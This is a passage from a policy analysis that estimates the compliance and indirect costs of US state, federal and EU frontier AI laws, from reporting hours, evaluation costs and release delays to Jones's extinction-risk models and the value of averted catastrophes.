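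The figure of 333 hours per company is a little misleading, because it comes from dividing BIS's estimated total by the largest number of companies the bureau thought possible. If only five companies were above the thresholds, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each. If the total is right, 333 hours is the lowest possible average, though the Chamber read it as the most BIS expected of any company.

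Two factors kept the estimate low. BIS had already sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to the developers it knew of, and those that had answered in full would only have to report changes. The proposed rule would also have companies report the results of any safety tests they ran, but would not require them to run tests, so the estimate covered only paperwork.

The rule seems never to have taken effect, so the argument over 333 hours was probably never settled by experience. LawAI, a legal think tank, had expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. The proposal carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as "now-repealed". AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule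 as not finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. The rule is also missing from the Commerce Department's entries in the federal *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal year 2025, though that list covers only actions under the ten-for-one order.

### The cost of evaluating a model

Rules that require new testing cost more than rules that require only existing information. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by an AI policy non-profit, estimated the cost of such rules for general-purpose models. It used Article 28b, a draft the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, because this was the strictest version then under negotiation. The final AI Act has different duties, so the memo is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how such costs can be estimated.

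The memo started with a model trained on 10²⁴ operations and added three costs:

- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** Five people work on it for three months. Three are operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers who try to make the model misbehave, on €424,906 a year. The second salary came from a job advertisement by Anthropic and works out at a little over €200 an hour.
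- **External evaluation, €101,162.** This was based on expert interviews and on the price of similar checks in other regulated industries.
- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** The Future Society took this from the Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems.

The total is about €824,000. For a model trained on 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times as many, the memo assumed that the internal evaluation would take 5⅓ months instead of three, because each tenfold increase in computing adds a third to the time. This raised the cost of the internal evaluation to €644,000. The cost of the external evaluation rose to €410,000 and the documentation cost stayed the same, for a total of about €1.4 million.

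In the memo's headline figures, compliance cost 1.34% of the investment in the smaller model and 0.07% of the investment in the larger one. The percentage falls because the investment rises by a factor of 33, from €61 million to almost €2 billion, while the compliance cost rises only by a factor of 1.7.

The €2 billion figure is debatable. About 97% of it is the purchase price of chips and other hardware, and the memo counts all of this toward one model, although a company can use the same chips to train the next one. If a company could rent the computing it needed for €100 million, the same €1.4 million would be 1.4% of the cost instead of 0.07%. The Future Society replies that cloud companies often lack large enough clusters, so developers have to buy chips and the scarce resource is capital. That is a fair point about what a developer needs to start, but the developer still has the chips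 after the training run. For a cost-benefit analysis, the amounts in euros are more useful than the percentages.

The memo made some cautious assumptions that raised those amounts. It used San Francisco salaries, assumed that the five-person team would be in addition to the company's existing testers, and allowed for a second external evaluation in case the model failed the first. In other ways, the amounts could be too low. Academics and non-profits were doing most external evaluations at the time, so there was no real market price. The memo also treated several of the draft's requirements as existing practice and gave no separate figure for cybersecurity, although protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service could easily cost more than all three items together.

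The same Future Society memo calls the compliance costs "negligible" and recommends tougher binding requirements for models at 10²⁴ operations than the negotiators were considering. The group therefore had an incentive to estimate costs low, the opposite of the trade associations' incentive, and its choices deserve as much suspicion as theirs. But it published its assumptions, so a critic can change the salaries or the number of staff and recalculate.

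The costs are also per model, whereas a rule's cost is normally stated per year. A company that released four models of the larger size in a year would pay for four rounds of evaluation but could probably reuse its quality management system, bringing its total for the year to about €4.6 million.

### A rough figure for the state laws

These inputs allow a rough estimate for a large developer subject to the California, New York and Illinois laws. Suppose the company spends 1,000 hours a year on frameworks, model reports and incident procedures, three times what BIS assumed for its quarterly reports. At $200 an hour, this costs $200,000. Suppose the yearly audit in Illinois costs $500,000, somewhat more than The Future Society's price for an external evaluation of the largest models. If New York recovered the $10.4 million it budgeted for the RAISE Act equally from ten developers, each would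 pay about $1 million.

The total is about $1.7 million per company, or $17 million for ten, before subtracting the cost of what they already do. The New York fee is more than half of it. The fee would probably be lower in later years, because part of the budget pays for computer systems, but in the first year an assessor could learn more from New York's budget than from debating how many hours compliance takes.

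This estimate leaves out the cost of being ready to report incidents and the cost of the safeguards a company promises in its own framework. To meet the reporting deadlines, a company needs people on call who can recognise an incident and know whom to tell, and it has to pay for this even in a year without incidents. Keeping an expensive safeguard that it would otherwise have dropped may cost a company far more than writing about it, though a company worried about this cost could promise less.

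The total cost of compliance depends more on the number of companies than on any of these details. By The Future Society's method, evaluating and documenting a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, costs about €980,000. The total would be about €10 million for ten such models and almost €200 million for 200, even if each company's cost stayed the same.

### Small costs for tens of thousands of firms

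California's privacy rules show the same effect on a larger scale. They require many businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data and to let consumers opt out of some automated decisions. Economists at a Berkeley consulting firm and California State University prepared the official assessment of the rules. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) sets out and criticises the inputs they used.

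The economists asked people in the industry how long a first risk assessment would take and settled on 120 hours. They priced an hour at $56.40, the simple average of the wages of an office clerk ($25.91), a compliance officer ($42.67) and a lawyer ($100.61). The assessment would therefore cost each business $6,768, about a fifth of what the BIS reports would cost each company at $100 an hour.

The state's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses. The economists did not know how many would have to do a risk assessment, so they estimated a first-year cost of $89 million if a quarter did, $177 million if half did and $354 million if all did. They used the average, $207 million, which is about 400 times the cost of the BIS proposal, even though each business would pay much less. For later years, they assumed 15% to 30% of that average, or $31 million to $62 million a year.

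The requirements for automated decisions cost more. The economists assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, for a first-year total of $835 million. For this estimate, they relied largely on their own understanding of how much the new rules added to existing ones.

Rinehart objects to the averaging because he thinks a rule meant for every business needs a top-line estimate that assumes every business complies. His preferred figures assume this and use the official wage rates. He is right that an average hides the upper end of the range, which legislators should see. But the risk assessment rule applies only to businesses that sell or share personal information, process sensitive information or use automated systems for important decisions. The three scenarios reflect uncertainty about how many businesses it covers, so the figure for all 52,326 works better as an upper bound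 than as the main estimate.

His objection to the wage rate is stronger. The official figures are based on each business doing the work itself, but many small ones would have to hire a consultant. At $148 an hour, a rate Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, a risk assessment costs $17,760 instead of $6,768. This matters less for frontier developers, which have their own lawyers and engineers, although their staff are expensive too.

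### Rinehart's ten-year totals

Rinehart then adds up the costs over ten years and discounts them at 2%. With the official inputs, he gets $4.4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28.3 billion for automated decisions. These totals are about nine times too high. For risk assessments, a first year at $207 million and nine later years at $31 million to $62 million add up to between $486 million and $765 million, and discounting would lower that sum.

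| | First year | Each later year | Ten-year sum, undiscounted | Rinehart's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessments, official average** | $207 million | $31–62 million | $0.49–0.77 billion | $4.4–7 billion |
| **Risk assessments, every business** | $354 million | $53–106 million | $0.83–1.3 billion | $7.6–12 billion |
| **Automated decisions, official average** | $835 million | $125–250 million | $2.0–3.1 billion | $18–28.3 billion |
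| **Risk assessments, every business, hours from Claude and Grok** | $1.2–1.7 billion | $0.44–0.71 billion | $5.2–8.1 billion | $47.3–74.1 billion |

The likely cause is double counting. In every row, Rinehart's total is close to 9.16 times the ten-year sum. Ten equal yearly payments, discounted at 2% with the first due immediately, are worth 9.16 times one payment. He seems to have added up ten years of costs, treated the sum as the cost of a single year, and then added up ten such years. The mistake doesn't affect his points about averages and wages, but his totals need to be divided by about nine.

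The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Rinehart asked three AI chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours each rule would take. For California's risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year and 150 to 240 in each later year, compared with official estimates of 120 and 18 to 36. ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250 hours in the first year and 40 to 150 afterwards. For the BIS reports, Claude estimated 1,140 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280, compared with the official 333.

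Rinehart's results only partly support his conclusion that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. ChatGPT's estimate for the BIS reports was below the official one, as was its range of 80 to 300 hours for the first year of the automated decision rules. The chatbots' estimates for the BIS reports also differed by a factor of four, and Rinehart had no record of actual hours to check them against. He calls the exercise a "gut check", which seems about right. The most interesting result is that all three chatbots' cost estimates for later years were much higher than California's. The official assumption that costs fall by at least 70% after the first year deserves a closer look, since over ten years it matters more than the first-year figure.

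He also says the risk assessments would cost about ten times the official estimate based on Claude's and Grok's estimates of the hours required. Part of that gap arises because their hours are applied to every business, while the official figure averages three scenarios. When both figures include every business, the gap is about sixfold.

For frontier AI, even the highest of these answers makes little difference to the total cost. The BIS reports would cost $3.4 million a year if each of 15 companies spent 1,140 hours a year on them at $200 an hour. The same proportional error in the hours estimated for California's privacy rules would add hundreds of millions of dollars to their cost.

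### How far advance estimates miss

Official estimates of paperwork burden have a poor record. According to Rinehart, a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 such estimates found that 76 did not convert hours into dollars. One had underestimated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated it by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the judgement of individual staff, some officials doubted their own numbers, and few agencies checked their estimates after they began collecting the information. The two extreme cases show how large the errors can be, but the errors were in opposite directions, so they do not justify raising every estimate.

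Research on other kinds of regulation suggests that estimates of total cost are too high more often than too low. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared predictions with later findings for 28 rules, many of them from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. For rules from those two agencies, predictions of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. The totals were too high largely because regulators had misjudged the baseline or because some companies did not comply, so the rules had less effect than planned. Where the predicted unit cost was too high, companies had often found a cheaper method that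 nobody had foreseen.

This pattern may not fully apply to frontier AI laws. Officials can overestimate the number of polluting factories by thousands, but frontier developers are few and well known. Compliance could still become cheaper as companies learn to use one document for several states or automate part of the work. A large overestimate would most likely come from counting existing work as a cost of the laws, because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks before the laws passed. Underestimates are more likely for new duties that no company performs yet, such as an outside audit of a safety framework, because they have no established price.

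Because so few companies are involved, the authorities could check their cost estimates much more easily than most regulators can. New York already collects a disclosure statement from each large developer. If it also asked for the hours and outside fees each developer spent complying with the law in the first year, the next legislature to consider a similar law could use actual costs.

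## Delay, lost innovation and competition as costs

If ten developers together spend about $17 million a year complying with the state laws, few people would oppose the laws for that reason alone. Critics worry more about *indirect costs*, the losses a rule causes beyond compliance spending. For example, a useful model might come out late, an investor might back something else, or a small company might give up competing with a large one. Because AI products can earn billions of dollars, even a small disruption could cost more than compliance.

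David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued in August 2026 against a proposed federal body that would test and approve AI models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and said the queue for approval would "slow us down horribly", according to Freedom Bunker's partisan profile *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

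### Delayed release

A developer whose model comes out late loses sales, and its customers go without the improvement. The customers' loss may well be larger, because people mostly buy things that are worth more to them than the price. But the net loss is smaller than it first appears, because the old model stays on sale and customers who can't wait may buy a rival's new one.

The clearest real case is from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced Claude models. Access to two models stopped on June 12 because of export controls and returned on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Customers went 19 days without products they had been using. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what this cost.

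The case shows that government delay is a real danger, but the government caused this delay without a frontier AI law. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his improvised interventions worse than anything President Biden had proposed. A statute that replaced such interventions with a defined procedure might reduce delay, and an assessor should count any reduction as a benefit of the statute.

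Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in autumn 2026 that would go some way towards this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and no other agency could suspend one. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said this power would not replace export controls. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his full statement. The government used export controls in June, so it could perhaps use them again.

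### What a week costs

Suppose a rule holds back a leading developer's new model for one week. The figures here are invented:

- The current model earns $26 billion a year, or $500 million a week, and stays on sale.
- The new model would add 20% to that, or $100 million a week. Half of the extra revenue would go on computing and other running costs.
- For each extra dollar they spend, users would get a dollar of benefit beyond what they pay.
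- The next model after this one arrives on schedule, so the developer never makes up the lost week.

The developer loses $50 million in profit and its users lose $100 million in benefit, for a total of $150 million. That is 88 times the developer's annual direct compliance cost ($1.7 million) and about nine times the annual cost for all ten developers. On these assumptions, a 19-hour delay would cost as much as a year of compliance for the whole industry.

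The weakest assumption is the users' benefit, which sales figures don't measure. The total is too high if many customers switch to a rival for the week, since the rival's profit and the customers' benefit from its product offset part of the loss. It is too low if every later model is also delayed by a week, because the loss then recurs with each one. But even if the example overstates the loss tenfold, a week's delay costs $15 million, nearly as much as the direct cost for all ten companies.

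### Which duties cause delay

An assessor should therefore check whether a rule delays anything before refining the estimate of staff hours. Most duties in the state laws probably don't delay anything.

| Duty | When the developer does it | Delay to a release |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework, yearly audit** | On a separate calendar | None |
| **Incident report** | After an incident | None |
| **Model report** | By the day of release, or before it under the EU Code | None if staff write it during testing |
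| **Required safety tests** | Before release | The time they take beyond the developer's own tests |
| **Official approval** | Before release | Testing time plus time in the queue |
| **Court order to halt a model** | In an emergency | Rare, but possibly long |
| **Waiting period** | After training | Its full length, for the uses it covers |

Required tests could delay a release by months or not at all, depending on when they start. The Future Society's memo assumed that five people would spend 5⅓ months evaluating a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If they started only when the model was otherwise ready for sale, the release would be delayed by about 23 weeks and the loss in the example would be about $3.5 billion, though the memo put the compliance cost for such a model at only €1.4 million. If they worked alongside the developer's own testers, there might be no delay. A legislature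 can help reduce the delay by letting developers submit the tests they already run.

The harm from an approval requirement is harder to avoid because the developer no longer controls the timetable. If an office can test ten models a year and receives twelve, the backlog grows by two each year. Sacks pointed to the years that American regulators take to approve drugs and aircraft. Drug approval depends on long clinical trials, so the comparison is loose, but his point about queues holds without it.

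On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules that would delay AI development. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests, and officials could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The wait wouldn't stop the developer from selling the model, but it would delay the next one. That delay is the purpose of the rule, so its value depends on the separate case for deliberately slowing AI development.

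Even these rules should be judged against what developers already do. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own and has postponed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If the 14-day wait became permanent, a 60-day rule would add 46 days for Anthropic and the full 60 for a rival that planned no wait.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval regime. Under liability, companies don't have to wait for approval, but one that fears lawsuits may still hold back a model voluntarily. Liability also works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

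### Research and investment that never happen

A rule can also stop a project before it starts. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). For a $1 billion project, a yearly compliance cost of $1.7 million is 0.17% of the investment, which is unlikely to change many decisions. The chance of losing the whole project matters more. If a law created a 1% chance that a court would permanently block the finished model, the expected loss would be $10 million, about six times the yearly compliance cost.

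How much innovation is lost is mostly guesswork, since nobody can survey projects that regulation prevented. Analysts could instead look for companies that train models just below a legal threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to do this and warn that regulators might respond by auditing training runs, which would cost companies and regulators money without making anyone safer.

Two corrections bring the estimate down. An investor who avoids an AI project usually puts the money somewhere else, so if the AI project would have returned 15% a year and the alternative returns 10%, the loss on $1 billion is $50 million a year. Some of the research that a rule prevents may also be dangerous. If a company drops a project because it can't protect the model from thieves, the assessment needs to count the lost product as a cost of the rule and the averted theft as a benefit.

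### Conflicting rules

Industry groups and many politicians object to rules that differ from place to place. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of a House draft from June 2026, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An opinion article, Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), adds that foreign governments and federal agencies are also making rules separately.

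For frontier developers, this cost is still small because the three state laws are nearly identical. Where they differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest version everywhere, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The duplication takes some staff time. Contradictory rules would be a more serious problem, because a company could obey one only by breaking another or leaving a market.

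Identically worded laws can still produce different results. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states may disagree about what counts as training compute. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data for it. If the legal threshold is 10²⁶, the model could be covered only in states that count the operations used to generate the data. Countries already differ more than this. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one, and Britain had not regulated the development of frontier models when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

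Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, would remove some of this cost. The June draft would have preempted state regulation of AI models for three years while requiring published frameworks and outside audits, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The immediate saving can't exceed what the state laws cost now, and the cost of meeting the federal requirements would offset part of it. Preemption could save more by preventing future state laws that contradict each other, but it would also block any worthwhile future state laws. Amodei's November proposal would instead set a federal minimum and let states go further, so states could still pass worthwhile laws, but the rules would still differ from state to state.

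### Fixed costs and the 10²⁵ dispute

Many compliance costs are about the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose staff time and an audit cost $700,000 a year. That is 0.003% of revenue for a developer with $26 billion in revenue, but 1.4% for a start-up with $50 million, roughly 500 times the share. If such costs drive small companies out, the remaining companies can raise their prices. Part of what buyers then lose goes to the sellers, so society as a whole loses less than buyers do, but slower innovation could add to the loss.

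Thresholds are supposed to keep regulation from burdening smaller companies, and where to set them became a public dispute in October 2026. Anthropic's draft bill treated models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. David Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). After Amodei's November proposals, Sacks said that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations used to train today's leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

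Neither account includes figures for what start-ups would pay. But Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. The EU uses the same threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in its Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Sacks directly. Cimino's statement addressed four other criticisms of the draft, about preemption, the power to block models, the harm thresholds and the lessons of the summer's security incidents. The company's best available answer is in the policy framework it published in June, on which it based the bill. That framework covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion,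 according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Sacks's objection is a good one if the bill drops this financial condition, but much weaker if the bill keeps it, because most start-ups would then be exempt whatever the compute line is.

The bill may also be hard to correct later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers it "pretty reasonable" but says it gives agencies almost no power to write regulations, unlike the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill (quoted in thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Congress would then probably have to raise an outdated threshold itself. The text is not final. After safety advocates objected that the bill made it too hard to stop a dangerous model, Anthropic said on October 20 that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

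### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem with *entity-based regulation*, in which a law applies to companies based on traits such as their yearly spending on AI research or computing. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by "thinking" for longer after a user asks a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, yet its training compute was almost certainly below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A compute threshold can therefore miss capable models while covering more and more ordinary ones.

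Four invented companies show how the trigger changes who pays:

| Company | 10²⁵ operations | State laws: 10²⁶ and $500 million revenue | 10²⁵, and $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research | $1 billion research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading developer:** 10²⁷ operations, $26 billion revenue, $10 billion research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Start-up:** 2 × 10²⁵ operations, $50 million revenue, $100 million research | Yes | No | No | No |
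| **Laboratory with no products:** 5 × 10²⁶ operations, no revenue, $2 billion research | Yes | Light duties only | Yes | Yes |
| **Maker of small, capable models:** 5 × 10²⁴ operations, $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion research | No | No | No | Yes |

The revenue test in the state laws exempts the start-up, but it also exempts the laboratory with no products, which might have the most dangerous model of the four. A research-spending test covers that laboratory and the maker of small models. It could also cover a car company that spends heavily on self-driving software and poses none of the risks in question, so a legislature would have to define carefully which research counts.

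A rule that applies only to companies above a certain size will miss a small company with a dangerous model. Exempting small firms lowers the cost of a rule, but it also makes the rule less effective if cheap models become dangerous, so an assessor who counts the savings should also subtract the lost protection.

### Lives lost to delay

The indirect costs so far have been in dollars. If AI leads to new cures, delaying it also means more deaths, which are much harder to outweigh. Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much existential risk a society should accept in return for AI's potential benefits, first in a working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, and then in a journal version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.

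In the working paper's simpler model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a small chance of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

$$\delta \times v \le g$$

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, the left side is 6% and society should go ahead, but at 2% it is 12% and society should stop at once.

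Even at 1%, society should stop eventually, because a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. The stopping point depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and society should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

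Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble and adds the possibility that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that a society should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
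| **1.01** | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. On Jones's scale, an average American's wellbeing today is 6, death is 0, and no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above 7. A rise from 6 to 7 therefore justifies at most a one-in-seven chance of death. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would produce part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

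This ceiling doesn't apply to the value of longer lives. With Jones's discounting, halving the death rate raises the value of a person's expected future years by a third, enough to offset a 25% chance of losing everything. Adding the benefit of faster growth brings the figure to 29%. Jones says mortality and existential risk are "in the same units" because both are chances of dying.

The results are sensitive to γ. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), gives a measured value of around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 10% for faster growth alone and 34% if the death rate also halves. When harsimony let AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the limit ranged from 8% to 52%, depending on the value assigned to additional people.

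Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a long future. If it also lengthens lives, future generations benefit too, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This is a reason for legislators to be cautious about using the model to set policy. Jones says the paper isn't meant to settle whether to shut AI down. He leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, and also spending on safety, which he covers in a 2025 model.

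A cost-benefit analysis should count the lives lost to delay alongside the lives a rule protects. If AI would halve a 1% annual death rate, each week of delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.01% of the population. In the United States, with about 340 million people, that is roughly 33,000 deaths, or $330 billion at $10 million per life. A rule that delayed the cures by a week would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.01 percentage points to save as many expected lives.

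However, a reporting rule that held back one company's model for a week would barely change the date of a cure, because rivals' models would still be available and clinical trials take years, so the rule should not be blamed for 33,000 deaths. If it delayed the cure by a thousandth of a week, the loss would be 33 lives, or $330 million, which is still more than twice the $150 million in the commercial example. Counting lives equally also makes delay look worse relative to extinction than it is, since most of the people who die while waiting for a cure are old, whereas extinction kills people of every age and prevents later generations from being born. An AI disaster could also set medicine back by years if it destroyed laboratories or led governments to shut down the models that researchers were using.

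## Putting a money value on an averted catastrophe

If a death from a delayed cure counts as a loss of $10 million, a death that a rule prevents should count as a gain of $10 million. Economists usually start from this price when they estimate *H*, the money value of the harm. For American deaths alone, it gives these figures:

| Event | American deaths | Value at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
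| **Smallest incident that meets SB 53's casualty threshold, if all the victims die** | 51 | $510 million |
| **A repeat of Covid-19** | 1.2 million | $12 trillion |
| **A catastrophe that kills five people in nine** | 189 million | $1.9 quadrillion |
| **Human extinction** | 340 million | $3.4 quadrillion |

The figure for extinction is about 110 times the annual output of the US economy, so nobody could pay it. Analysts can use it only by multiplying it by a small change in probability. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points would be worth $34 billion by this method.

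### Where the $10 million comes from

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from surveys or from people's behaviour, such as the jobs they take. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar but safer job and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year. Dividing $1,000 by the extra risk gives a VSL of $10 million. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European ones tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

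Avoiding a 1% chance of death should be worth $100,000 per person, which is 100 times the $1,000 value of avoiding a 1-in-10,000 chance. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. The $100,000 figure is extrapolated from studies of risks about a hundredth as large.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley want to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they care only about people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. His estimates for the next 100 years are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. They then work out an American's own risk:

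1. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% per decade, because ten decades at that rate add up to 17%.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion out of at most 9 billion people. An American's chance of dying in one is therefore at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or 1.03%.
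4. About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which brings the average down to about 1%.

They put this at about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

More than half of the total comes from AI. Ord's 10% estimate for AI gives a risk of 1.05% per decade, or about 0.6% per American after the five-ninths adjustment. This estimate is also the most speculative of the three. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. AI could perhaps cause one by taking control without killing 5 billion people, but the calculation counts every such case as mass death. Shulman and Thornley also concede that the danger may be lower this decade than in later ones.

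They next cost a ten-year package of prevention measures:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| **Pandemic defence in President Biden's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten** | $176.4 billion |
| **A network that tests waterways and wastewater for new pathogens** | $122.4 billion |
| **A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention** | $0.8 billion |
| **Measures against nuclear war** | Up to $10 billion |
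| **AI safety research and governance** | Up to $10 billion |
| **Total** | $319.6 billion |

They round this up to $400 billion and assume that the package lowers the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For each American, five-ninths of that is about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people this saves 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount the benefit at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes. Their own preferred assumptions make it look far better:

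| | Cautious version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk reduction** | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| **Value of a statistical life** | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| **Discount rate** | 7% | 3% |
| **Value today** | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| **Benefit for each dollar of cost** | $1.60 | $20 |

They conclude that the US government should fund the whole package, at a cost of roughly $40 billion a year or $120 per American.

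The figure of 0.1 percentage points has the least support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and argue that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This claim is modest, since 0.1 points is about 5% of the decade's risk, while the preferred figure of 0.5 points is about 27%. But it is still an intuition, and the cautious version fails if the true figure is below about 0.06 points.

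The result also depends on whether the analyst values whole lives or, as health economists often do, years of healthy life. At $100,000 per healthy year, the cautious benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, an old benchmark that American researchers still cite, it is about $206 billion and the package as a whole fails the cost-benefit test, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still pass. They argue that the $50,000 figure has no particular justification and hasn't kept up with inflation since the 1990s.

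A second argument supports the pandemic measures, which account for about 94% of the itemised cost. One estimate put the American cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures cost, and history gives at least a rough idea of how often such pandemics occur. The AI measures have no comparable historical record, so the case for them depends on the forecasts.

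### Jones's model of how much to spend

Charles Jones, whose earlier model asked how much extinction risk to accept in return for AI's benefits, later took the arrival of AI as given and asked how much to spend on making it safer. The answer in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, depends on a condition that holds when spending is at its best level:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

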